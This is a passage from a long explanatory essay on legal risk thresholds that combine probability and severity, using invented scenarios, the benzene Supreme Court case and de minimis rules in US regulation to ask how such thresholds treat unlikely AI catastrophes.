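# How legal risk thresholds that require both high probability and high severity treat unlikely AI catastrophes

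## What a conjunctive risk threshold is and how it can exclude unlikely catastrophes

A risk threshold is a line that a legislature, regulator or company draws in advance between risks that call for action and risks that do not. Rules on workplace chemicals, nuclear plants, aircraft and flood defenses contain such thresholds, and so do the newer laws on artificial intelligence. Many of them depend on both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. A threshold is conjunctive if the law covers a harm only when it is both likely enough and serious enough.

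A conjunctive threshold works reasonably well for ordinary hazards. But it can exclude enormous but very unlikely harms, because no amount of severity can make up for a probability that is too low. Some of the harms people fear from advanced AI, such as its use to build a biological weapon, may be of this kind.

### What "risk" means in law and engineering

Safety engineers use the word "risk" more narrowly than most people do. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international standard, defines it as a combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the guide as the root of many product-safety standards. The EU's AI Act defines risk in nearly the same words (European Commission, *Article 3*). Neither definition includes a rule for combining probability and severity,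 and much of the dispute over unlikely catastrophes is about how to combine them.

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), a founding paper of modern risk analysis, describes a risk as the full list of things that can go wrong, with the probability of each and the damage that would follow. The paper objects to the obvious rule of multiplying probability by damage. For a single scenario, multiplication can equate a rare disaster with a frequent minor accident, which are "clearly not the same thing at all". Adding up the results for every scenario gives only the average damage.

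The probability of harm depends on which event is measured and over what period. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that the chance of harm from any one interaction with an AI system may be tiny, while the chance that some interaction causes harm during a year is large. A company that wants a low estimate can use the per-interaction figure. Similarly, a yearly chance of 0.1 percent grows to about 2 percent over twenty years, if the years are independent. If a law sets a 1 percent minimum without stating a period, that risk falls below the minimum when measured over one year and above it when measured over twenty.

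### Four tests and five invented disasters

In this section, p is the probability that an event happens in a given year, and S is the number of people it would kill. The legal minimums for each are p* and S*. The five scenarios below are invented and don't describe any real technology. In scenario E, everyone alive dies.

| Invented scenario | Yearly probability | Deaths | Expected deaths a year | Conjunctive test | Expected-harm test | Reciprocal test | Severity-first test |
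|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 5 | 0.5 | no | no | yes | no |
| B | 2% | 100 | 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| C | 0.1% | 100,000 | 100 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| D | 0.001% | 10 million | 100 | no | yes | no | yes |
| E | one in a billion | 8 billion | 8 | no | yes | no | no |

Scenarios can be plotted on a chart with severity increasing to the right and probability increasing upward, where each step along either axis is a tenfold increase. Frequent small accidents sit at the top left, and tail risks, which are very severe but unlikely harms, sit at the bottom right. The British government's National Risk Register, which Touzet and colleagues reproduce, uses a similar chart with the axes swapped.

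**The conjunctive test** is

p ≥ p∗ and S ≥ S∗

Suppose the threshold requires a probability of at least 1 percent and at least 50 deaths. The region covered is then a rectangle in the upper right of the chart, with a flat bottom edge at 1 percent. The flat edge is a problem because the required probability stays at 1 percent whether a scenario would kill 100 people or 8 billion. Only B falls inside the region. A kills too few people, and C, D and E are too unlikely, even though C's expected deaths are fifty times B's.

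**The expected-harm test** is

p × S ≥ k

where k is a minimum number of expected deaths. On the chart it covers everything above a straight line that slopes down to the right, so a harm ten times as large needs only a tenth of the probability. With k at one death a year the test covers B, C, D and E.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose expected harm as the common unit for measuring the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and biological weapons. For each route of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm of a success. They then subtract the same product calculated without AI, and add up the differences across all routes. The method's main weakness is its lack of reliable inputs. Their cyber calculation uses illustrative values they chose themselves, and they found the evidence on biological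 weapons too thin to support any figure. One assessment in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) suggests that companies do not supply the missing probabilities either. It gave a developer's policy a score of zero on the criterion of stating risk tolerance as severity times probability, and none of the specific risks in that policy had a numerical probability.

Multiplying probability by severity doesn't guarantee that the worst outcomes count either. An extremely severe harm can come out as a minimal risk if its probability is low enough, which Gasiola and colleagues call the "blind spot" of expected risk. In the invented example, raising k from one death to ten excludes scenario E, human extinction, because it has only 8 expected deaths. C and D remain above the threshold with identical scores, although D kills a hundred times as many people.

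**The reciprocal test** is

p ≥ f(S), where f falls as S rises

The covered region lies above a downward curve, and the expected-harm test is the special case in which f(S) = k/S. How steeply the curve falls determines whether it covers the most severe scenarios. For example, the gentler curve f(S) = 0.1/√S requires a probability of 1 percent at 100 deaths, and the required probability falls to a tenth for every hundredfold rise in deaths. This curve covers B and C, and also A, since there is no separate severity minimum. At D's 10 million deaths it requires about 0.003 percent, but D has a probability of only 0.001 percent. E falls short of its required probability by a factor of about a thousand. A legislature could therefore write into a statute the principle that graver harms need less probability and still leave out the two worst scenarios on the list.

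**The severity-first test** has two steps:

S ≥ S∗, and only then p ≥ a low floor

If the first step sets a severity cutoff of 50 deaths and the second a probability cutoff of one in a million, the test covers B, C and D. Gasiola and colleagues give a practical reason for checking severity first. Probabilities are hard to estimate, so a regulator may want to estimate them only for systems whose possible harm is grave enough to matter. They interpret the EU's AI Act as leaning towards this order.

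Considering severity first changes the order of the questions, but a test with a fixed probability floor (the lowest probability at which the law treats a harm as a risk it covers) is still conjunctive. On the chart, it is the same rectangle with its bottom edge ten thousand times lower, and E fails this test just as C, D and E failed the first. The word "and" in a statute is therefore a poor guide to whether the statute leaves out catastrophes. That depends on whether the statute has a probability floor and how high it is.

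### Where the severity floor sits

The severity floor, the smallest harm a law covers, attracts less attention than the probability minimum because catastrophes easily exceed it. A fixed floor only separates harms that meet it from harms that don't. If the floor is 50 deaths, an event that would kill 51 people and an event that would kill everyone both meet it, and the floor itself gives a regulator no reason to start with the second.

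Harms above a severity threshold can vary widely in size. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two laws on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI), define catastrophic risk by death or serious injury to more than 50 people or by more than $1 billion in damage. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, sets the threshold for "catastrophic" at roughly a tenth of the world's population. That is about 800 million people, or 16 million times the number in the two laws.

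A fixed threshold can also exclude serious harms that fall just below it. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes a cyber breach that does documented psychological harm to 10,000 users but misses both of SB 53's figures. The same paper credits those figures with providing a clear trigger point, which is the main advantage of a fixed threshold. The threshold alone does not scale duties to the size of the harm, but a legislature can reduce the problem by adding such scaling.

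### One scenario at a time, or the whole technology

So far the tests have been applied to each scenario separately. Suppose instead that all five scenarios belong to a single technology and that no two of them happen in the same year. Kaplan and Garrick's method sorts the scenarios by damage and adds up their probabilities, starting from the worst, to give the chance of at least a given amount of damage. The chance of 50 or more deaths is about 2.1 percent, so the technology as a whole passes the conjunctive test. If the law's duties cover the whole technology, they apply to C, D and E as well as B.

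They fall under the law only because of B. If an engineer finds a cheap fix that removes B, the chance of 50 or more deaths drops to about 0.1 percent and the law no longer covers the technology, even though it would still have 208 expected deaths a year. Such a test covers a technology that has mid-sized accidents, and its worst outcomes may then get attention too, but the test excludes a technology that works well nearly all the time and fails enormously when it does fail.

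A scenario-by-scenario test can miss most of the expected harm. Together the five scenarios carry 210.5 expected deaths a year, and B accounts for 2 of them, less than 1 percent. In a heavy-tailed distribution, as Perrier (2025) writes in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, "rare extreme events dominate aggregate risk". Perrier derives conditions under which losses from AI would follow this pattern, but uses a toy model without data, so whether they do is still open. If they do, a probability floor set at the level of everyday accidents would exclude most of the harm.

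### Risk to one person and risk to many at once

A catastrophe can also look small when it is measured by individual risk, which is the chance that a given person comes to harm over a stated period. Societal risk is the chance that an event harms at least a given number of people together. One measure can be high while the other is low.

American agencies have mostly used the individual measure. *Why De Minimis?* (Adler 2007), a study of legal cut-offs for small probabilities, collects examples. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does not require cleanup of an inactive waste site if the extra lifetime cancer risk, at a reasonable maximum exposure, is below 1 in a million. One of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals amounts to a maximum yearly chance of 1 in 2 million that an average person living near a reactor dies promptly in an accident.

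Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses measures of both individual and societal risk. Under *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, its account of how it makes decisions, an individual risk is broadly acceptable if the yearly chance of death is below one in a million. HSE also sets a societal threshold for any single major industrial activity, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. HSE considers the individual threshold insufficient because an activity may expose each person to a low average risk while the total risk across the population is more than society will accept.

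Spread the invented scenarios evenly over 8 billion people and the point becomes extreme. C and D each give any one person a yearly chance of death of one in 80 million. For E the chance is one in a billion, a thousandth of HSE's individual line, although E is the end of the human species. All five together come to about one in 38 million. A regulator who looked only at individual risk would find nothing here to regulate. HSE's societal line, at 0.02 percent a year, would pick out B and C. D and E would stay below it unless the regulator extended the line to larger death tolls, which HSE mentions as possible. (HSE wrote the criterion for industrial sites and warns that it may not suit other kinds of risk, so this is a comparison of arithmetic only.)

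### What the threshold decides

Being left out by a threshold can mean several things, depending on what the threshold controls.

Some thresholds determine whether a law applies at all, and these often use a stand-in for risk that is easier to measure. The EU's AI Act, for instance, classes general-purpose models as posing systemic risk if their training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a figure that doesn't measure the probability or severity of harm. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) accept computing power as a first filter for choosing which models to scrutinize, but not as a measure of whether a model is safe enough to release. Exclusion at this stage is the most complete kind because, if no law applies, nobody has a legal duty to study the harm, and evidence that it was more likely than people thought may never turn up.

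Other thresholds determine whether an agency may issue a rule under a law that already applies, by requiring it to make a finding first. In its 1980 benzene decision, summarized on Justia, the US Supreme Court required a finding of "significant risk" before the government could set a workplace health standard. The Clean Air Act worded its requirement differently. The EPA could regulate a fuel additive once it determined that the emissions "will endanger public health or welfare", according to the law reporter ELR's summary of *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a case about leaded gasoline.

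A third group sets the maximum risk at which someone may sell a product or run a plant. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A manufacturer has to keep the risk below that ceiling, whereas a threshold for agency action is a floor that the risk has to exceed before the agency acts. Scenario D, at one in 100,000 a year, would exceed both a one-in-a-million floor for agency action and a one-in-a-million ceiling for sale, and either result means more regulation. A very small number in a safety rule therefore doesn't by itself show that the law ignores small probabilities. In aviation, it means that the regulator objects to even a very small chance of disaster.

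Adler adds that some rules allow risks below the threshold and ban those above it, while others only require a further inquiry into costs, benefits and available technology once a risk crosses it. A high threshold does more harm when it triggers an inquiry than when it triggers a ban, because investigating an unlikely catastrophe costs far less than prohibiting the technology that might cause it.

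People who agree on this arithmetic still disagree about which test the law should use. Some think a regulator must prove a significant risk before acting, because otherwise it could restrict almost any activity on a guess. Others think the law should ignore risks below some very small probability, since attention and money are limited and remote possibilities are endless. Supporters of the precautionary principle hold that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection when the possible harm is catastrophic. A fourth view is that probability and severity trade off, so a government may act on a smaller chance when the harm would be greater.

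## The case for proving a significant risk before regulating

The best-known American authority for making a regulator prove a significant risk before it acts is a 1980 Supreme Court case about benzene. Benzene, an industrial solvent and a component of gasoline, causes leukemia in people who breathe enough of it. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the legal limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1. The oil and rubber industries challenged the new limit and won five to four. Stevens (1980) wrote the lead opinion in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*. Only two other justices joined all of it, and the five in the majority gave different reasons for the result.

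### How OSHA arrived at 1 part per million

The 10 ppm limit dated from 1971, and OSHA's research arm had thought it strict enough to prevent blood disorders other than cancer. In 1977 the same researchers reported at least five times the expected rate of leukemia among people who had worked with benzene at two Ohio plants in the 1940s. Nobody knew exactly how much benzene those workers had breathed, but the industry did not dispute that it causes cancer.

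OSHA chose 1 ppm for reasons that had little to do with the size of the risk at 10 ppm. Nobody had shown that any level of exposure was safe, and the agency's policy in such cases was to assume that every exposure carries some risk. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 required it to choose the standard that best ensures, "to the extent feasible", that no employee suffers material harm to health. OSHA took this to mean the lowest limit that industry could meet without financial ruin, and it settled on 1 ppm. When it invited comments on the proposal, it asked whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible limit but not whether 10 ppm was dangerous.

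There was little evidence about the risk at 10 ppm. A Dow Chemical study found three leukemia deaths among 594 workers, compared with 0.2 expected at the normal rate, and those three had apparently never been exposed to more than 2 to 9 ppm. Dow's researchers declined to call this proof because the three had probably handled other suspected carcinogens and there were no leukemia deaths among workers with much heavier benzene exposure.

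An industry witness used a dose-response curve, which relates the amount of exposure to the chance of disease, to estimate that the stricter limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years. OSHA rejected the estimate, and the witness himself called it "slightly better than a guess". OSHA forecast costs of $266 million for engineering controls, about $200 million in the first year for monitoring, medical tests, training and respirators, and $34 million a year after that. About 35,000 workers would breathe less benzene.

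### What the plurality required

Stevens concluded that OSHA had skipped a finding the Act requires. The Act defines a safety standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to provide safe employment. He reasoned that a safe workplace need not be free of all risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. So before OSHA tightens a limit, it must find that workers face a significant risk under the existing one and that a change would reduce that risk. It can consider how far to go, and at what cost, only after making that finding.

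He also placed the burden of proof on OSHA, which had to show that it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 ppm posed a significant risk. OSHA had instead asked industry to prove that a safe level existed, which industry could not do.

Stevens gave two examples to explain "significant". A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant. But if the odds are one in a thousand that regularly breathing gasoline vapor will be fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and do something about it. He left it to the agency to judge risks between these two.

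The two examples differ less than they seem to, because the first is a risk per drink and the second is a risk from long exposure. Someone who drinks five glasses of water a day for 45 years has about 82,000 drinks. At one in a billion each, the total risk is about one in 12,000, a twelfth of the risk that Stevens thought a reasonable person might act on.

In context, the requirement is much looser than the one-in-a-thousand figure suggests. Stevens wrote that it was not a "mathematical straitjacket" and that OSHA had no duty to calculate the exact probability of harm or to support its findings with anything close to scientific certainty. The agency could use conservative assumptions, and risk overprotecting workers, as long as reputable scientific thought supported those assumptions. It could also order air monitoring and medical tests for workers whose exposure was below the legal limit,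 then tighten the limit if the results were bad.

The one-in-a-thousand figure began as one of two examples in a part of the opinion that only three justices supported. These qualifications and the burden of proof appear in the same part. A fourth justice, Lewis Powell, joined the parts that require a finding of significant risk, but not this one.

### The other opinions

Powell thought OSHA had found a significant risk, at least in general terms, when it concluded that the hazard justified spending hundreds of millions of dollars. He called it a close question whether the evidence supported that finding, but agreed that OSHA had failed to prove its case. He thought OSHA could rely on the weight of expert opinion if no known method could produce a reasonable numerical estimate. He would also have required the costs of a rule to bear a reasonable relationship to its benefits. A year later,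 in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a cotton dust standard that OSHA had set without comparing costs and benefits.

William Rehnquist voted against the benzene limit on constitutional grounds. In his view, Congress had faced a choice between saving some statistical number of lives and sparing industry the expense, and had avoided it by writing "to the extent feasible" and leaving the decision to the agency. He would have struck down that sentence of the Act as it applied to substances like benzene and made Congress decide.

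Thurgood Marshall dissented, joined by three other justices. He argued that Congress had already settled the question, since the Act refers to ensuring that "no employee" suffers material harm and does not require proof of a significant risk. He also thought the required finding would often be impossible. Leukemia can appear from two to more than twenty years after exposure, and employers had only recently been required to reduce benzene to around 10 ppm, so direct evidence about low doses would not exist for a long time. Meanwhile, Marshall wrote, workers would bear the burden of the medical uncertainty. He argued that an agency that had to produce a number anyway would either do nothing or mislead the public with speculative assumptions.

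Stevens replied that OSHA had not tried to estimate the risk. It had rejected the industry's curve partly because it believed the law required absolute safety. The two sides were closer on unquantifiable risks than the tone of the opinions suggests. Marshall counted at least five justices, including himself and Powell, who accepted that OSHA may regulate a risk that nobody can quantify.

### What OSHA did next

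OSHA gathered more data, and its *Benzene* (1987) reduced the limit to 1 ppm averaged over an eight-hour day. The Court had rejected the same figure before, but this time it lasted. OSHA's 2025 proposal, also titled *Benzene*, recounts that the agency concluded in 1987 that workers faced a significant risk. *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016), in the industrial hygiene magazine The Synergist, reports that OSHA's analysis predicted 10 deaths per 1,000 workers even at 1 ppm. Feasibility kept OSHA from setting a lower limit.

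Workers had meanwhile spent nine more years under the old limit. *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation*, a study from the Mount Sinai School of Medicine, combined exposure figures for 238,000 workers with dose-response data from three earlier studies. It estimated that exposures above 1 ppm between 1978 and 1987 would eventually cause 30 to 490 extra leukemia deaths. At the industry witness's rate of two deaths every six years, the delay would have caused about three deaths.

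The one-in-a-thousand example became OSHA's working benchmark. In *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014), a review of its own rulemaking, the agency explains that it treats one extra death per 1,000 workers over a 45-year working life as clearly significant. That is a yearly risk of about one in 45,000. The agency adds that the benzene decision does not require it to use this figure, and that in its formaldehyde rule it suggested a risk approaching six in a million could also be significant.

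The benchmark helps determine whether OSHA may act, but how strict a limit it can set depends on feasibility, so the remaining risk can be well above one in a thousand. When OSHA (2006) cut the limit for hexavalent chromium, a form of chromium that causes lung cancer, from 52 to 5 micrograms per cubic meter of air, it estimated that exposure at the new limit over a working life would still cause 10 to 45 extra lung cancer deaths per 1,000 workers.

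The requirement had its greatest effect when OSHA tried to regulate many chemicals together. In 1989 it lowered the limits for 212 substances and set new ones for 164 more. It generally relied on studies showing harm at levels the existing rules allowed, adding a safety margin where it thought fit, rather than calculating a risk for each substance. OSHA expected the changes to prevent an average of 683 deaths a year. Industry groups and unions challenged only 23 of the limits, but in 1992 a federal appeals court threw out the whole set because OSHA had not quantified the risk from individual substances or shown that each industry could comply.

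OSHA started again with a list of 60 priority chemicals, narrowed it to 20 and then 7, studied those for several years, and issued no rule. Exposure to some of them had fallen, and for others the economic analysis would have taken too many of the agency's resources. As of 2014, OSHA had exposure limits for about 470 substances, most of them unchanged since 1971, while an industry estimate put the number of chemicals in significant commercial use at about 8,300.

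The same test can also support repeal. *OSHA Key Player in DOL Deregulation Wave*, from the law firm Fisher Phillips, describes an OSHA proposal to drop a lighting requirement for construction sites because, the agency said, it "does not reduce a significant risk to workers".

### Why require the finding at all

The most practical argument for the requirement is that possible hazards far outnumber those anyone can afford to remove, so a rule against a trivial risk can lead to deaths by diverting money from serious ones. At the time of the benzene case, a government list of suspected workplace carcinogens had 2,415 entries. Powell argued that if OSHA had to reduce every significant risk without regard to cost, the result would be "a lower effective level of safety" than if it weighed each rule's benefits against its cost. Rehnquist quoted a federal review commission making a similar point,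 that an employer who must spend without limit on one hazard has less left for others, including life-threatening ones.

Benzene shows how much this argument depends on the estimate. OSHA's forecasts put the cost of the 1 ppm limit at about $730 million over nine years. If the industry witness was right, that is around $245 million for each life saved, and the money would almost certainly have done more good elsewhere. With the Mount Sinai figures, the cost per life saved is between $1.5 million and $24 million. This assumes that everyone complied and that the limit would have prevented all the deaths the study counts. The equipment would also have kept working after 1987. A regulator who refuses to estimate can't tell these cases apart, which supports Stevens. But the width of the range supports Marshall, because an honest estimate in 1978 might have been almost anywhere within it.

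Proving that a risk is significant also takes resources. OSHA says the analyses it performs to satisfy the courts are so demanding that they limit its ability to address the worst risks first. The agency has an interest in saying so, but its record after 1992 is consistent with the complaint. The appeals court is partly to blame, because it wanted risk figures for individual substances even though Stevens had said exact figures were unnecessary.

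Another argument for requiring proof of a significant risk is that it limits an agency's power. Under OSHA's policy, Stevens wrote, expert testimony that a substance probably causes cancer would have justified strict controls at any dose, no matter how small the risk or how many experts thought it insignificant. One agency could have imposed enormous costs on thousands of workplaces for little benefit. If the agency must first find a significant risk, it has to give a reason that a court can check and an opponent can dispute. This argument is harder to answer than the one about resources because it holds even if officials are competent and well-meaning.

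Rehnquist's concern was democratic accountability. Voters can remove a legislator who decides that cheaper fuel justifies a certain number of deaths, but they can't remove an agency official. Stevens shared some of this concern and suggested that a law letting OSHA regulate without any showing of significance might be unconstitutional. The same concern applies to the Court if Marshall read the Act correctly, because Congress had then told OSHA to protect every worker as far as feasible, and unelected judges changed that policy.

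The closest position in AI policy is the call for quantified thresholds. Anterola and colleagues want thresholds that allow comparisons between companies, outside audits and eventually enforcement. They would use indicators such as benchmark scores to estimate the harm that AI adds. OSHA had to do something similar for benzene, by showing how workers were affected under the existing limit and what a lower one would change. But the proposal from Anterola and colleagues concerns how to measure risk, and someone could accept it without believing that a government must prove that a risk is significant before regulating it.

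An AI version of the full benzene argument would add that second step. Almost any capable model has some chance of helping someone cause a disaster, much as OSHA assumed that any dose of a carcinogen has some chance of causing cancer. A regulator who could act on that possibility alone could control the whole industry. But Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any figure, so nobody could regulate that risk if the law demanded a number. Under the looser test that Stevens and Powell described, an agency could still try to make its case from expert opinion and cautious assumptions.

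### Benzene and one-off catastrophes

Everyone in the benzene case agreed on the severity of the harm, which was leukemia or another blood disease in individual workers. The dispute was about how many workers would get it at 10 ppm, so Stevens did not need to say whether a graver harm could be significant at a lower probability.

One could conclude that the benzene decision does not address catastrophes. Stevens accepted that whether a risk is "significant" is largely a policy question, and his reasonable person would presumably worry more about a one-in-a-million chance of losing a city than about the same chance of losing one life. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" to AI and argues that it would justify regulating existential risk even without conclusive evidence. Stevens did not require conclusive evidence either,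 so this position is closer to the benzene decision than it sounds.

The opposite conclusion is that the reasons behind the decision apply more strongly to catastrophes. Benzene had killed people at high doses, and OSHA was estimating the risk at lower doses from those real deaths. There are no deaths to extrapolate from when an event has never happened. If severity could make up for any lack of evidence, an agency could justify almost any rule by describing a bad enough outcome, which is the kind of unlimited power that troubled Stevens.

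Both conclusions have some merit, but the second supports only the demand for a reasoned finding, not the use of the one-in-a-thousand benchmark here. That benchmark measures the risk to each person. Invented scenario C has a 0.1 percent yearly chance of killing 100,000 people somewhere in the world. Over 45 years, it gives each person a risk of death of about one in 1.8 million, far below the benchmark. For human extinction, each person's risk is the same as the chance of the event, so extinction would meet the benchmark only if its probability over 45 years reached one in a thousand. The expected deaths would then be 8 million. Marshall described a smaller version of this problem in 1980: a risk can be slight for any one employee and still kill many in a large workforce.

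The burden of proof can also exclude a catastrophe. Suppose experts think there is a 40 percent chance that a chemical kills one worker in a hundred and a 60 percent chance that it is harmless. The expected toll is four deaths per 1,000 workers, four times the benchmark. But the chemical is more likely than not harmless, so the agency loses on a strict reading of Stevens's test. Further studies may settle the matter for a familiar chemical, but disagreement about whether a technology can cause a disaster could last until one happens.

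Waiting for proof also has different consequences for benzene and for AI. Stevens could tolerate a limit that was too lax because monitoring and medical tests would reveal the mistake and OSHA could correct it. OSHA did correct the benzene limit, though the delay may have caused hundreds of deaths. A single event that kills millions allows no such correction. An AI law could keep the monitoring part of his approach by requiring model testing and incident reporting before anyone has proved a significant risk. That would help only if there were measurable warning signs before the catastrophe.

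## The case for ignoring very small risks

The benzene decision made an agency prove that a risk was large enough to regulate. Many agencies also set a level below which a risk is too small to act on. Lawyers call such a risk de minimis, after a Latin maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. The two levels can be far apart. OSHA treats one extra death per 1,000 workers as clearly significant, while the best-known de minimis figure in American regulation is a one-in-a-million chance of getting cancer over a lifetime.

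### Where one in a million came from

Mantel and Bryan (1961) proposed a way to work out safe doses of carcinogens from animal experiments. The method needed a target, and they defined "virtual safety" as a risk of one in 100 million without deriving that number from anything.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) borrowed the method in 1973 for drugs that farmers give to livestock. Federal law allowed a carcinogenic animal drug only if no residue of it was detected in the meat, so the FDA had to decide how small a residue the test must be able to detect. It proposed Mantel and Bryan's risk of one in 100 million, which it called "arbitrary but conservative". Its final rule in 1977 raised the figure to one in a million.

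*The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979*, a set of notes on the FDA's published notices, collects the agency's reasons for its choice of risk limit. The FDA concluded that a limit of one in 100 million would be too restrictive, without enough public health benefit to justify it. It wanted a level that would not significantly increase cancer and would otherwise be "as high as possible". The agency found it difficult to choose between one in a million and one in 10,000, and took one in a million as the more cautious option. Outside suggestions had ranged from one in 20,000 to one in 100 million.

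Kelly (1991), in *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, concluded that the one-in-a-million figure has "no scientific or regulatory basis". When Kelly asked agencies where it came from, one federal office replied, "You really shouldn't be asking these questions." Nobody derived the number from evidence, but the FDA did give policy reasons for it. Those reasons were about traces of veterinary drugs in food, which expose many people to a tiny risk each, so they have little bearing on an event that might kill many people at once.

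### How agencies use small-risk cutoffs

Regulatory programs use a risk of one in a million in different ways. Adler describes a Clean Air Act provision that requires the EPA to consider tighter emission limits for an industry once the most exposed person's lifetime cancer risk exceeds that figure. The FDA uses it as a ceiling when licensing some carcinogenic food additives, and measures the risk to someone who eats more of the additive than 90 percent of consumers do. The National Academies report that after a 1987 court decision on air pollution, the EPA held that a risk of one in 10,000 might be acceptable for the most exposed person, but aimed to keep the risk below one in a million for as many people as possible.

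Adler counts a rule as de minimis whenever a policy choice depends on whether a probability falls below some low threshold, and this definition includes much larger probabilities. The Army Corps of Engineers has designed many levees for the "100-year flood", which has a 1 percent chance of being exceeded in any year, and ignored anything bigger. If floods are independent from year to year, there is about an even chance that a bigger flood will reach such a levee within 70 years.

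In 1990, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tried to adopt a general cutoff for radiation. Its policy on exposures "below regulatory concern" would have let it exempt some low-level waste and consumer products from regulation. The limit was 10 millirem a year for any one person, or 1 millirem if the product was in wide use. The policy also set a criterion of 1,000 person-rem a year for the combined dose of everyone exposed. A product that gave each user 1 millirem a year would reach that level with a million users. Congress revoked the policy in the Energy Policy Act of 1992, after strong public opposition.

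### What the courts allowed

Courts have often let agencies ignore trivial risks even when the statute does not mention an exception. In the D.C. Circuit's *Monsanto Company v. Kennedy* (1979), manufacturers challenged an FDA ban on plastic beverage bottles made with the chemical acrylonitrile. The FDA reasoned that the chemical was a food additive because some of it would migrate into the drink. But by that logic almost any container would be an additive, because when two substances touch, a little of each always passes into the other. The court sent the case back and told the FDA that it could disregard an amount "so negligible as to present no public health or safety concerns", as long as it explained why.

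Harold Leventhal, the judge who wrote that opinion, stated the principle more generally in *Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979), a case about air pollution permits. He wrote that an agency can probably make exemptions where regulation would "yield a gain of trivial or no value", unless Congress has been "extraordinarily rigid". An agency can't make them merely because a rule's costs exceed its benefits.

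In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit held that the Delaney Clause was too rigid to allow an exception for trivial risks. The version of the clause for color additives forbids the FDA to approve any additive that it finds causes cancer in people or animals. The FDA had approved two cosmetic dyes that caused cancer in laboratory animals, because a scientific panel estimated the lifetime risk to users at no more than one in nine million for one dye and one in 19 billion for the other. The court agreed that these risks were trivial but ruled against the FDA, "with some reluctance", because Congress had told the agency to weigh several factors for other hazards but had not let it do so for carcinogens. A House committee had also considered and rejected letting the FDA permit carcinogens in minute amounts.

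The judges saw that the clause could make people less safe. A manufacturer that can't use a carcinogenic dye with a one-in-20-million risk may switch to one that is toxic in some other way and carries a one-in-10-million risk.

In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), the Ninth Circuit reached the same result for four carcinogenic pesticides in processed food. The EPA argued that an exception would make the law more sensible, and the court answered that only Congress could change the law. Cross's *The Consequences of Consensus* recounts that Congress did so in 1996, when it took pesticide residues out of the Delaney Clause. The livestock rule that had introduced the one-in-a-million figure also faced a legal objection. A 1995 Justice Department opinion, which the Medical and Public Health Law Site reproduces, concluded that the FDA could not declare meat free of residue when a test had found some, even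 if the amount posed no significant risk.

An agency may therefore be able to ignore small probabilities even when the statute doesn't mention them. But Leventhal's test is about the benefit of regulating, which depends on severity as well as probability. Eliminating a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of 10 million deaths would save an expected 100 lives a year, which is hard to call trivial. None of these cases involved a harm of that kind.

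### What 132 cancer decisions show

Travis, Richter and colleagues (1987), in *Cancer risk management*, reviewed 132 federal decisions about carcinogens to find out how much risk led agencies to act. They used the estimates officials had at the time, including the lifetime risk to the most exposed person and the expected number of cancer deaths a year. These estimates were upper limits. For saccharin, the estimate was 1,200 deaths a year, and the FDA thought the real number could be anywhere from zero to 1,200.

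The risk level at which agencies acted depended on the expected number of deaths:

| Expected deaths in the exposed population | Agencies always acted above a lifetime risk of | Agencies never acted below a lifetime risk of |
|---|---|---|
| Few, as in a small population | about 4 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Many, as when the whole US population is exposed | about 3 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |

Between these levels, agencies based their decisions mostly on cost. They regulated a substance if the cost per life saved was below about $2 million and otherwise left it alone.

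So the floor varied, but much less than the number of people exposed. Where Travis and colleagues had population figures, the exposed groups ranged from 9,700 people to 230 million, a factor of about 24,000, while the floor varied by a factor of 100. A risk of one in 10,000 for each of 9,700 people comes to about one expected cancer, while one in a million for each of 230 million people comes to 230. Population size alone did not predict much either. Travis and colleagues found the pattern only when they compared individual risk with expected deaths.

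Regulators had also become more tolerant of risks to small groups. Before 1980, according to Travis and colleagues, they generally accepted a risk of one in a million whatever the size of the population. The decisions that left small groups with higher risks all came after 1983. In one of them, the EPA declined to regulate radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants because the expected number of deaths was low, though it conceded that the "relatively high risk" to the most exposed people might have justified a rule by itself. Agencies used the expected number of deaths mainly to justify leaving a few people at higher risk. With one exception, they did not act on individual risks below one in a million, however many people were exposed.

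The study describes a pattern identified afterwards, mostly in decisions from the Reagan administration, that the agencies had not announced as a rule. It also covers only cancers that would occur one at a time, so it doesn't show what the same officials would have done about a small chance of a million deaths on one day.

### Why ignore small risks at all

Adler offers a cautious defense of cutoffs, based on the limits of human attention. A perfectly rational official with unlimited time would have no use for one. To judge a policy, this official would consider how well things would go if a given disaster happened and if it did not, and weight each by its probability:

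value = P(disaster) × (expected welfare with the disaster) + (1 − P(disaster)) × (expected welfare without it)

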